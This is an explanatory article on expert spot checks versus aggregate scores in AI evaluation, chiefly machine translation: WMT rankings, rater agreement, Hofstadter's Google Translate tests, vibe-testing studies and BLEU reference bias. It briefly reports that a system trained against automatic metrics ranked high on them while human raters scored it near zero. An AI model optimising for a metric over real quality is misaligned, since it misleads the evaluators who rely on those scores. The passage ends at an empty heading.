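# Expert spot checks and aggregate scores in judging AI quality

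## What are a spot check and an aggregate score?

Spot checks and aggregate scores are two common ways to judge how good an AI system is. A spot check is a small, informal test in which someone tries the system on material they chose and judges the output directly. For example, a patent lawyer might paste three claims from a Japanese filing into a translation program and read the result. An aggregate score is one number that summarises a system's results over many test items, raters or tasks. A research group might produce one by running the same program on two thousand sentences of news and publishing an average.

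The lawyer wants to know whether to trust the program with patents, and cares little about how it handles football reports. The research group wants to know how the program compares with its rivals on average, on the same fixed test set. Neither result answers the other question, because a program can top a ranking and still get patent claims badly wrong, or get three claims right and be mediocre at nearly everything else.

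*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about how they choose between language models, and 86% had come across a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public. Their informal comparisons are called vibe-testing, which the paper defines by two personal decisions, what to test and how to judge the response.

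Those two decisions can be split into four, which are part of any verdict on quality, formal or informal: which items to test, who judges the output, what the judge sees, and how to combine the judgments. Two careful evaluations of the same system can differ in any of these choices.

Most aggregate scores are one of a few kinds. In automatic comparison, a program measures how closely the output resembles a reference translation, which is a human translation of the test text. BLEU, the best-known such measure, counts the short word sequences that the two share. For averaged human ratings, people grade the outputs and the organisers take the mean. The raters often use direct assessment, scoring one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions a system gets right, such as the share of programming problems for which its code passes a prepared set of checks.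 In pairwise voting, people look at two outputs and pick the better one. Many public leaderboards rank chatbots by these votes.

Machine translation has the longest published record on this subject, largely because of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers run shared tasks, in which they release new source texts, research groups and companies submit translations by a deadline, and the organisers rank the results. WMT began as a workshop in 2006, when *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) compared the systems of 14 teams using about 180 hours of volunteer judging. For the twentieth edition, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs. For the 2026 edition, set for 28–29 October in Budapest (WMT, 2026),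 *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) called for entries in up to 20 pairs, including English into Ligurian and Northern Sámi.

### Which items go into the test

The 2006 workshop happened to test this. Most of the competing systems were trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament, which also supplied 2,000 of the test sentences. At a late stage, the organisers added 1,064 sentences from political and economic editorials without telling the teams. Koehn and Monz found that the average BLEU score fell from 26.63 on the parliamentary text to 20.37 on the editorials. Human ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved fell from 3.58 to 3.08 on a five-point scale.

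The ranking of the systems also changed with the type of text. Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, was the only entrant whose makers had not tuned it to parliamentary speech. For English into French, human raters placed it somewhere between second and seventh out of seven on the parliamentary sentences, but first on the editorials.

Practical limits also shape a test set. Kocmi and colleagues drew their 2025 texts from news, social media, speech, fiction and education, partly so that annotators without specialist knowledge could judge them. This is sensible for a contest across so many languages, but it leaves out patents, medicine and law, where a specialist would start a spot check.

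### Who judges

The judge may be a program. The 2025 automatic ranking, a blend of five metrics, put a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic. Human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1, which the metrics had ranked well below it, and 78.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and that metrics with no information about the target language would probably miss this. A reader from Cairo would notice the wrong variety within about a sentence. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had also used automatic metrics as a training signal, which may have raised its automatic rankings generally.

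Human judges have their own problem, which is that they disagree. Researchers measure inter-rater agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of cases in which two raters agree, and P(E) is the proportion in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

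*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that when judges used a five-point scale to grade how well a translation read, two judges gave the same grade 40% of the time. Judges who picked grades at random would match 20% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25, a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On a widely used scale, values up to 0.2 count as slight agreement, up to 0.4 as fair, up to 0.6 as moderate and up to 0.8 as substantial. The 0.25 may overstate the judges' agreement beyond chance, because the 20% assumes that they use all five grades equally often. If they mostly use the middle grades, they will match by chance more often.

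Judges were not very consistent with themselves either. When they saw the same translation twice, they gave it the same grade 63% of the time. Ranking translations from best to worst worked better than grading them. Two judges agreed on 58% of ranking comparisons, against a chance level of one third, for a kappa of 0.37.

Raters' expertise also matters. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank the same translations from Chinese. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.254 among the professionals and 0.13 among the researchers. Five people is a small sample, but agreement was low in both groups, which is a good reason to pool many ratings rather than rely on one. Pooling cancels random differences between raters,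 but it doesn't correct an error that all of them overlook.

### What the judge sees

Translation researchers usually distinguish adequacy, which is how fully a translation conveys the meaning of the source, from fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language. The scales at the early WMT workshops ran from "None" to "All" for adequacy and from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English" for fluency.

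A rater needs something to compare a translation with to judge its adequacy, but can judge its fluency from the translation alone. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave adequacy raters the source text and two translations, and asked which translation expressed the source text's meaning more adequately. They showed fluency raters only the translations and asked, "Which text is better English?"

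A German sentence from the 2007 workshop shows why the difference matters. It is a question about whether the United States can keep up its occupation of Iraq if it cannot provide the people with food, health care and other basic services. One system's translation began "The US can maintain its occupation, if they cannot offer", which is tolerable English but turns the question into a statement with a question mark at the end. Another system wrote that the country "can maintain its employment", which is odd enough for any reader to notice, whereas the first error is harder to catch without the source.

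In practice, raters struggle to judge fluency and adequacy separately. Callison-Burch and colleagues found the two grades so closely correlated that they wondered whether the distinction was real.

Raters who do not know the source language must rely on the reference translation, so its errors lead to errors in their ratings. One annotator at the 2006 workshop estimated that up to 10% of the test sentences lacked a correct reference. Some translators had not worked sentence by sentence, and others had replaced a name with a pronoun that made sense only to someone who had read the previous sentence.

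A grade also depends on what else is on the screen. The 2006 judges saw five systems' versions of a sentence together, and Koehn and Monz noticed that they used the grades to rank them. If one version was perfect and two had small flaws, a judge tended to give 5, 4 and 3. If all of them were muddled, the same judge might give 4, 3 and 2, so a 4 in the bad batch went to a far worse translation than a 4 in the good one. Someone who spot-checks a single program's output measures it against a private standard, often the translation they would have written themselves.

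### How the judgments combine

A person making a spot check seldom calculates anything and may judge the work by one serious mistake, such as an error in a contract. An aggregate score adds up all the results, so a reader comparing two totals has to know whether the difference between them is meaningful.

The usual tool is a test of statistical significance, which estimates how easily luck could have produced a difference as large as the one observed. Koehn and Monz used a simple version called the sign test. They cut the 2,000 parliamentary sentences into 100 blocks of 20 and checked which of two systems scored higher on each block. Equally good systems should each win about half the blocks, like heads and tails of a fair coin. Suppose one system wins 20 blocks and loses 80. The chance that a fair coin gives at most k heads in n tosses is

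p = 0.5^n × (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k))

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i blocks out of n. For k = 20 and n = 100 that comes to less than one in a billion, and luck is no longer a serious explanation. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when this probability is below 5%. With 100 blocks the weaker system must win no more than 41. At 42 wins against 58, the verdict is that nobody can tell.

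That verdict depends on how much data there is. Computing BLEU on another thousand sentences takes almost no effort, and in 2006 it was computed on all 3,064. With that many sentences, the sign test could separate three quarters of the pairs of systems. Human ratings covered only 300 to 400 sentences per system and separated about half of the pairs. So when an evaluation finds no significant difference, the two systems may be equally good, or the test may have been too small or too insensitive to tell them apart. The 2018 claim that a machine had matched professional translators of Chinese news rested on a finding of no significant difference.

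Averaging has another effect, and no amount of extra data cures it. Suppose that 98% of a system's use is ordinary material, which it handles correctly 96% of the time, and 2% is some specialist niche, where it succeeds 60% of the time. The overall rate is

0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.9528

or 95.3%. If the system failed on every single niche item, the total would still be 94.1%. In a test of 1,000 items there would be about 47 failures, and only 8 of them would come from the niche. Anyone scanning the failures for a pattern could easily miss it. Yet for the person who works in that niche all day, four answers in ten are wrong.

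A rival that succeeds 95% of the time on everything would have a total of 95.0% and rank second on a leaderboard, but the specialist should choose it. The score and the specialist's judgment are both correct. They rank the systems differently because they weight the items differently.

Overall scores can also hide failures in medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) found that performance could differ by up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases, which the overall figures concealed. These subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled, or hard to tell apart visually. A system that reads scans well on average can keep missing an uncommon but aggressive cancer.

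Evaluators can address this by reporting results by subset, and some do. Kocmi and colleagues break their human scores down by type of text, and the best result for English into Estonian was 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on transcribed speech. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how such models handle rare facts, leaderboards seldom publish such breakdowns. A breakdown can also only cover groups that somebody labelled beforehand. The subsets in the medical study were "hidden" because nobody had labelled them. A radiologist who has seen the rare tumour before can pull a few such scans from the archive and test the model on them, even if the test set has no label for that tumour.

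## What do practitioners do when they test a system on their own material?

Practitioners usually take something they know well, run it through the system and compare the result with what they would have produced themselves. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who also translates literature, did this with Google Translate for an essay in The Atlantic, *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). Google had recently rebuilt the program around neural networks, and Hofstadter had read articles suggesting that human translators would soon do little more than fix a machine's mistakes. He wrote that the prospect frightened him and that he hoped trying the program would reassure him.

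### Hofstadter's three passages

Hofstadter began with what he called a trap, a short English remark about a couple who own everything in pairs, with "his car and her car" and the same for their towels and libraries. This is hard to translate into French because the French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not with the owner. Google's version had "sa voiture et sa voiture", which could mean his car twice, her car twice or one of each. It also made "hers", meaning one library, plural. Hofstadter's own French specified the owners, with "sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui". He expected the program to translate this back into English easily, but it returned "his own car and his own car" and made all the towels and libraries his too. Nearly all the words were right, but the sentence no longer distinguished his things from hers, which was the point of the remark.

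The German passage came from a book by the mathematician Karl Sigmund about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists of the 1920s and '30s. It describes nationalist professors who wanted to keep undesirable people out of the universities. Sigmund adds that female scholars were out of the question anyway, and that people agreed on few things more. Google translated that last sentence as "And scientists did not question anyway; There were few of them." The program ignored the feminine ending of the German noun, Wissenschaftlerinnen, so its translation doesn't mention women. Hofstadter also objected to "the odd" as a translation of die "Ungeraden", which he translated as "undesirables". He would have explained the word "habilitation" too, since few English readers know that it is a qualification for university teaching.

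The program did worst with Chinese. Hofstadter chose a passage from *We Three*, a memoir by Yang Jiang. In the passage, her husband, the novelist Qian Zhongshu, moves to a committee translating Mao's selected works after a year of working at Tsinghua University. An old friend takes a rickshaw from the city to congratulate him. After the friend leaves, Zhongshu tells his wife that the job worries him.

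Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, replied to Hofstadter within days in *Don't blame Google Translate* on Language Log. He translated the passage himself before looking at Hofstadter's version and ran the passage through Google Translate again, which gives two machine translations and two human ones.

| Part of the passage | Google, Hofstadter's run | Google, Mair's run | Hofstadter | Mair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
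| Zhongshu's other duties | "He is still a graduate student" | "He still holds the post of graduate student" | "still supervising his graduate students" | "in charge of graduate students" |
| The committee's leader | Xu Yongjian | Xu Yonglian | Xu Yongying | Xu Yongying |
| Zhongshu begins to speak | "the book of fear in the book said to me" | "Zhong book said to me in fear" | "Zhongshu turned to me uneasily and said" | "Zhongshu anxiously said to me" |
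| The friend's idea of the job | "South study walking" | "Southern study walk" | "South Study special aide" | "the emperor's literary aide" |
| How to approach the job | "not for meritorious service, but for nothing" | "Do not seek meritorious service, but never before" | "all you can hope for is to do it without errors" | "just try to avoid making mistakes" |

The strange "book" comes from Zhongshu's name, whose second character means "book". The name occurs three times in the Chinese, and Mair's run got it right twice while Hofstadter's never did. Mair labelled his run the "regular" version and Hofstadter's the "deep learning" one, so the two runs may have used different programs. Both described Zhongshu as a student, although he was supervising students.

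"South study walking" is a literal translation of a phrase that Hofstadter did not know. He searched the web and found that in the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) the phrase was the title of a scholar who helped the emperor draft official statements. The friend's remark seems to liken translating Mao to serving at court, but an English reader could not tell this from either machine version.

Hofstadter concluded that the program had no understanding. In his view, it related words to other words, whereas a translator reads a passage, forms ideas about the situation and then looks for a way to express them in the second language. He attributed the impression that the program understood to the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to assume that software which handles words fluently must know what they mean. The effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Hofstadter doubted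 a friend's suggestion that a database a million or a billion times bigger might let the program translate anything almost perfectly, because he thought more text would not supply ideas. He thought machines could translate well some day, but only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are.

He also dismissed bar graphs that put machines close to human quality, saying such measurement "reeks of pseudoscience". He asked how anyone should score the sentence about the couple, where the program got most of the words right but missed the point.

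### The replies

Mair accepted that the errors were easy to find, but wrote that nobody in their right mind would expect a machine to do as well as a skilled translator. He thought Google Translate was useful for getting the gist of a text in a language one can't read. Many users want just that, and Hofstadter conceded that they were happy with the service. But anyone relying on either machine version of the Yang Jiang passage would wrongly believe that Zhongshu was a graduate student, and the sentence reads so smoothly that they would have no reason to doubt it.

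Mair's readers were divided as well. Several found the program good enough for everyday German or Spanish. One reader in Taiwan had just tried it on a restaurant review of about 50 characters and could not tell whether the reviewer recommended the place. Another, Philipp Angermeyer, pointed out that people also use it to write in languages they don't know, so they can't tell when it produces gibberish.

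Some commenters also found faults in Hofstadter's own translation from the German. He had translated "am schutzlosesten", which means "most defenceless", as "most likely to be dismissed". Google's "most vulnerable" was closer. "Ungerade" normally describes odd numbers, and one commenter took Sigmund's use of it as a mathematician's pun. Google's "the odd" keeps part of the pun, which Hofstadter's "undesirables" loses. Hofstadter had checked his version with two native speakers, including Sigmund himself, who presumably did not mind the free wording. Even so, anyone who marks a machine down for departing from their own translation should allow for mistakes in that translation.

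Knowing German well qualifies someone to see that a translation is wrong, but not to say what went wrong inside the program. Hofstadter wrote that the program chose "odd" because its database nearly always paired that word with "ungerade". A doctoral student in language technology complained that he was guessing, since a neural system could in theory use the context and many other things might have led to the wrong choice. Another commenter noticed that the German text in the essay had "in frage" with a small f, where standard spelling requires "in Frage" or "infrage". With a small f, the word looks like a form of the verb "to ask", which may be where "did not question" came from. If so, the misspelling explains part of the worst sentence, though not the missing women.

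The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit, in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), agreed that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators, but he rejected the argument that machines must therefore translate as people do. He compared that argument to complaining that an aeroplane does not really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. For Shallit, what matters is whether the translation is any good. He also noted that he could translate a passage about war without having been in one, so a translator evidently need not have experienced everything in the text.

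A commenter on Shallit's post defended Hofstadter, arguing that he was asking how intelligent the translator was, and that by intelligence he meant the ability to make analogies, notice patterns and use concepts flexibly. Shallit answered that this was too vague to test. The two sides were partly talking about different things, but Shallit's argument about the future is stronger. The three passages are good evidence that the 2018 program lacked something that human readers use, but they can't show that only ideas and experiences like ours would supply it, because Hofstadter assumed that from the start.

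### What became of the errors

Nobody seems to have published a re-run of all three passages on a current language model, so it is unknown whether each error persists. In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) reprinted Google's French translation of the sentence about the couple and had Google translate it back into English. The result included "his car and his car". This test is weaker than Hofstadter's because the French they put in was already ambiguous.

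Some individual errors have certainly disappeared. Languagehat's *More on AI Translation* quotes a translator who remembered a program mistranslating an insurance brochure. It turned an asthma programme run by HIP into Spanish for "asthma of the hip". ChatGPT translated the phrase correctly, even without the rest of the brochure.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has kept a better record. Since 2016 he has collected simple sentences that translation programs get wrong, and he retests programs on them from time to time. The March 2023 edition, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023), reported steady improvement but also many easy sentences that the best public systems still mistranslated. One is very similar to Hofstadter's trap. In the French sentence, Henry sits down between Marie and the stage and blocks "sa vue", which can mean his view or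 her view. The view must be Marie's, but Google Translate, Bing Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Bing Chat all wrote "his view".

Davis also changed sentences one word at a time, which makes a spot check more informative. For "The doctor and her sister shouted to Jacques, but they weren't loud enough", French needs the feminine "elles" for "they". Google, Bing Translate and ChatGPT used the masculine "ils". When he replaced "doctor" with "secretary", all three switched to "elles". The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the systems most likely associate doctors with men.

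Google Translate got 14 of the 20 test items wrong, ChatGPT got 13 wrong, and Bing Chat, which Davis presumed was running GPT-4, got 10 wrong. Davis kept sentences that had caused failures, so these counts are not error rates for ordinary text, and he warned readers not to treat the collection as a benchmark. Comparing results over time is more useful, and they don't always improve. DeepL translated "My neighbor is a woman" correctly in June 2019 but got it wrong from December 2019 to March 2023.

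Hofstadter returned to machine translation in August 2022 with *Wacky Jabber*, published in Inference. He granted that the programs had improved "by leaps and bounds", then gave them a much stranger text, a paragraph of invented words that only look Swedish. Google, DeepL and the Chinese program Baidu replaced the invented words with real ones. Google translated one phrase as "it remained undisturbed", where Hofstadter would have used nonsense such as "it blubbed untwickly". The three versions had little in common, and none of the programs indicated that the original was meaningless. Hofstadter again concluded that they understood nothing.

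The test exposes a real fault, since the program confidently translates nonsense. But almost nobody needs a program to translate invented Swedish, and people who make typing errors want it to guess the word they meant. Moving to a harder test once the old errors become rarer is also a problem. If mistakes on the Sigmund and Yang Jiang passages were evidence against understanding, then correct translations of such passages should be some evidence for it.

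Hofstadter's forecast about bigger databases now looks wrong about translation quality. Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, notes that large language models translate very well although developers do not train them specifically to translate. He estimates that the models and their training text are both about a thousand times larger than those of dedicated translation systems. Scale plainly helped a great deal, but more changed than the amount of text, so this is not a clean test of what Hofstadter's friend proposed. Whether such models understand what they translate is still disputed, and *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on the criteria for understanding.

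### Vibe-testing language models

Most people who try out a language model on their own work want to know which model to use or whether a product is ready, not whether the model understands. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models to find out how companies make such decisions. Their fields included healthcare, law and education. One product writes up doctors' conversations with patients, where a small error could reverse a diagnosis. Another writes stories to teach children mathematics, and the stories have to be both enjoyable and sound as teaching.

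Informal "vibe checks" were among the ten evaluation practices found in the interviews. Earlier research had often treated manual testing as a stopgap until better metrics arrived, although teams at Microsoft still spent about three quarters of their testing effort on it. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that it is necessary because the systems' output varies from run to run and often has no single right answer. Interviews can show why people rely on vibe checks, but not whether the checks lead to good decisions. The teams interviewed could often see that a product was failing but couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model or the search component that supplied it with documents. Hofstadter could likewise see that "the odd" was a mistake, but not which part of the system had caused it.

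Itzhak and colleagues surveyed mostly technical volunteers and found that 82% had vibe-tested language models. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. Since 92% of the respondents used AI every day, vibe-testing is probably far less common among users in general.

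The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models, which they chose by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, then checked the results by hand. The comparisons differed in what people tested, such as the type of task and how much they left unsaid in the prompt, and in what they looked for, such as tone, clarity or how much effort an answer took to read. The sample included only reports with a concrete test and an opinion about the result, so it shows how people vibe-test but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

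To see whether these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues built an automatic imitation of vibe-testing:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user, such as a novice Python student, into a profile of what that person would ask and what they value in an answer.
2. It rewrites standard programming problems to suit the profile, for example by asking for a concise answer or stressing efficiency.
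3. Two rival models solve each problem. If only one produces code that passes the tests, it wins.
4. Otherwise, language models acting as the user compare the answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, and the pipeline weights their preferences by what that user cares about.

Any change of wording can affect a model's answer, so the researchers also ran neutral paraphrases that added nothing about the user. The table shows the share of problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the company's smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

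| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

The personal paraphrases reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner, while the neutral ones changed almost nothing. The preferred model clearly changed in 5 of the 16 combinations of four model pairs and four imaginary users. In three others, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from roughly level with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B to winning at least 90% of the time.

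The shift seems to have happened because GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor. A beginner would prefer the longer explanations when the prompt was a bare programming problem, but GPT-5.1 could adapt once the prompt reflected what a beginner wanted. Personal testing here mostly showed that the benchmark's prompts were unlike a beginner's, rather than exposing a hidden weakness in the stronger model.

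All of these preferences came from simulated users. The language-model judges agreed with each other 78% of the time (a kappa of 0.39, only fair agreement). Six graduate students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the researchers had picked easier comparisons, on which at least two of the judges already agreed. The human check covered 32 comparisons, and only 8 of them used rewritten prompts, so there is little evidence that real beginners would change their minds in the same way.

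### Why a practitioner's verdict differs from the score

A practitioner may disagree with a benchmark because they tested different material. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, had ChatGPT translate two Chinese social media posts, two news articles and a short story known to be hard for machines. The first four translations were fairly good, but the story gave cause for "grave caution". A translator of fiction would have rejected a system that someone testing only news would have approved. Such disagreements are the easiest to settle, because the people who run a benchmark can add short stories to it.

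A practitioner may also apply stricter or different criteria to the same material. In the row of original prompts in the table above, the programming problems were identical for all four users, but GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons when the judges imitated a beginner and 91% when they imitated an advanced developer. More test items would not remove this difference. Mair and Hofstadter disagreed in the same way about whether a rough idea of a Chinese memoir was worth having, and both could be right for their own purposes.

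In other disagreements, the less expert judge is wrong because they lack knowledge that the expert has. Someone who doesn't know German can tell that "There were few of them" is an odd way to end Google's paragraph, but not that the sentence was supposed to be about women.

Testers also differ in how much expertise they have. When Hofstadter looked up the emperor's aide, he also gave Google Translate a Chinese web page on the subject, and mocked the output, in which the Yongzheng Emperor sets up "military aircraft". In his own version, which took him hours, the emperor founds "an official military ministry". Most readers would have accepted that, but the reference book Mair consulted, a dictionary of official titles in imperial China, calls the new body the Council of State.

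## Why can BLEU favour a translation that readers rate lower?

Hofstadter asked how anyone should score a translation that gets most of the words right but misses the point. BLEU will often score it highly, because BLEU only measures how much wording an output shares with a reference translation. It doesn't use the source text, and a word that differs from the reference lowers the score by the same amount whether it is a harmless synonym or a serious mistranslation.

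### How to calculate BLEU

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. "Victoria Park" is a 2-gram. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each length n from one to four, count the n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference, and divide by the total number of n-grams in the output. This gives the precision pₙ.
2. While counting, credit an n-gram no more often than it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, known as clipping, the output "the the the the" would have a perfect p₁ against any reference that contains "the".
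3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product.
4. If the output is shorter than the reference, multiply by a brevity penalty (BP).

With c for the length of the output in words and r for the length of the reference, the formula is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c is less than r, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference translation is "the annual lantern street festival will be held at Victoria Park". One system gets a single word wrong and writes "the annual prison street festival will be held at Victoria Park". Another correctly writes "Victoria Park hosts the annual lantern street festival".

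| | Wrong word ("prison") | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 10/11 | 7/8 |
| 2-grams | 8/10 | 5/7 |
| 3-grams | 6/9 | 3/6 |
| 4-grams | 5/8 | 2/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | exp(1 − 11/8) = 0.687 |
| BLEU | 74.2 | 40.9 |

The translation that mentions a prison scores much higher. Its wrong word breaks a few matching word sequences near the start but leaves the rest intact, whereas the paraphrase changes the verb and the word order. The paraphrase also loses points for being three words shorter, but it would score only 59.5 without that penalty. BLEU penalises short outputs because precision doesn't measure what they leave out. The fragment "the annual lantern street" has perfect precision at all four sequence lengths, but the penalty lowers its score to 17.4.

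Suppose the person who wrote the reference had chosen the paraphrase instead. The original reference, though a good translation, would then score 40.4. The translation that mentions prison would score zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the new reference.

BLEU scores for single sentences are erratic, and its designers meant it for whole test sets. BLEU adds up the matches and the totals across all the sentences before dividing, so one unlucky sentence makes little difference. But adding more sentences doesn't help if the reference resembles one system's wording throughout.

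### One set of outputs, three references

Most test sets have only one reference, which makes this kind of bias hard to see. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) had three for *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They started with the English reference that WMT had published for its 2017 Chinese news test, then commissioned two more. Translators wrote one from scratch, under instructions not to use online translation programs, and editors produced the other by correcting the output of Google Translate.

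The Microsoft researchers scored several systems against each reference. They also asked bilingual raters to score the translations from 0 to 100 against the Chinese source, so no reference could influence the human scores.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, WMT reference | BLEU, from-scratch reference | BLEU, edited Google reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 28.07 | 20.70 | 29.90 |
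| Sogou, best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | 26.37 | 19.71 | 30.69 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 | 24.38 | 17.12 | 28.82 |
| Google's public translator | 54.1 | 33.56 | 17.70 | 46.97 |

Google's translations are the same in every column, and the human raters ranked them last. They beat Microsoft's best system by 5.5 BLEU points against the WMT reference and by 17.1 against the edited version of Google's own output, but lose by 3.0 against the from-scratch reference.

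The professional translators and the researchers who ranked some of the same translations for Läubli and colleagues also placed Google's far below Microsoft's, so the low human rating was not a quirk of the crowd workers who gave it.

Google leads in the last column because people who correct a machine's draft leave most of the acceptable wording alone, so the finished text still shares long sequences with the draft. *The Helsinki Neural Machine Translation System* (2017) describes the same effect in a much smaller test with Finnish. On 68 sentences, a neural system scored 25.0 and an older statistical system 50.2 against the usual reference. The researchers then corrected each system's output just enough to bring it up to the quality of the reference, and used the corrected versions as references. The scores rose to 70.5 and 76.0, and the gap shrank from 25 points to less than 6, which suggests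 that most of the original gap came from the reference's choice of words.

It is harder to explain why the original WMT reference favoured Google. The raters found no significant difference between the two public translators, and their BLEU scores against the from-scratch reference are within a point of each other. Yet Google leads by more than nine points against the WMT reference, so the WMT reference must resemble Google's output for some reason other than quality.

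Some of the people who produced the WMT reference may have started from Google Translate. Hassan and colleagues had observed that references often come from crowd workers, sometimes through translation agencies, and that these workers often use online translation programs. But this is not direct evidence about the 2017 test. WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), the announcement for that year's contest, describes the test sets as professionally translated. It also states that half of each set began as English news, so the "reference" for that half is the original English article, not an edited translation from Chinese. Google's system might also have had some of those articles in its training data, and the BLEU scores can't show which explanation is right.

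A poor reference does not fully explain the problem either. The raters also scored the references, without knowing which they were, and gave the WMT reference 62.1 and the edited Google reference 67.3. The Google reference still produced the more misleading ranking, even though the raters judged it the better translation.

Using all three references at once didn't fix the ranking, with Google's translator scoring 59.37 and Microsoft's best system 45.64. BLEU credits a word sequence that appears in any reference, so one reference that resembles a system's output is enough to keep that system ahead.

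### Reference bias

Researchers call this problem reference bias. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020), translations that happen to resemble the reference get inflated scores, and correct translations that differ from it lose points.

The bias can hide real improvements. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, built a program that rewrites machine translations to sound more natural. They translated ordinary text into English and back, then trained the program to recover the original from the result. Human judges thought it improved the translations in every case, but BLEU scores fell on test sets where the reference was itself a translation.

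One explanation is translationese, the simpler and more regular language that tends to appear in translated text. BLEU scores a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. Human translators often keep the word order of the source, and so do machines, which gives their translations many sequences in common. A program that rearranges the sentence the way a native writer would loses those matches, so BLEU can score its translation lower even when readers prefer it.

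In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) changed the reference instead of the metric, asking linguists to paraphrase the German reference for a 2019 WMT test. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists made only small changes, so the researchers told them to paraphrase "as much as possible". One English headline reads "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation keeps that order, while one paraphrase begins with the problems in Harlem's churches.

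The researchers then compared the BLEU ranking of 22 systems with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.72 with the original reference and 0.79 with the paraphrase. Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs, so if there were no ties, BLEU put about 32 pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking with the original reference and about 24 with the paraphrase.

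That improvement is useful but doesn't solve the problem, and it came from a reference that raters considered slightly less accurate than the original (81.8 against 85.3). Freitag and colleagues suspect the gap arises because free translations are harder to rate. Combining the original, a second translation and paraphrases of both gave a tau of only 0.75, which agrees with the Chinese result that more references don't necessarily help.

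Companies still run into reference bias. Amazon has a large stock of hand-corrected translations whose drafts came from older machine translation systems. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *StalePO* that the corrected texts keep much of the old systems' vocabulary and syntax, and are usually worse overall than a current model's output. In Hindi, for instance, the company's style guide asks for conversational words, often borrowed from English, while the older translations use formal words derived from Sanskrit. A new translation that follows the guide is better but has a lower BLEU score.

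The Amazon team therefore judged its new training method without reference translations. A language model checked each translation for seven kinds of fault, and the share that passed every check rose by 14.9 percentage points. Professional translators ran the same checks on 2,000 Hindi segments and found a rise of 13.8 points. The model and the translators agreed less well on individual checks. For example, the pass rate for fluency rose by 16.5 points according to the model and 37.3 according to the translators.

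### What BLEU is good for

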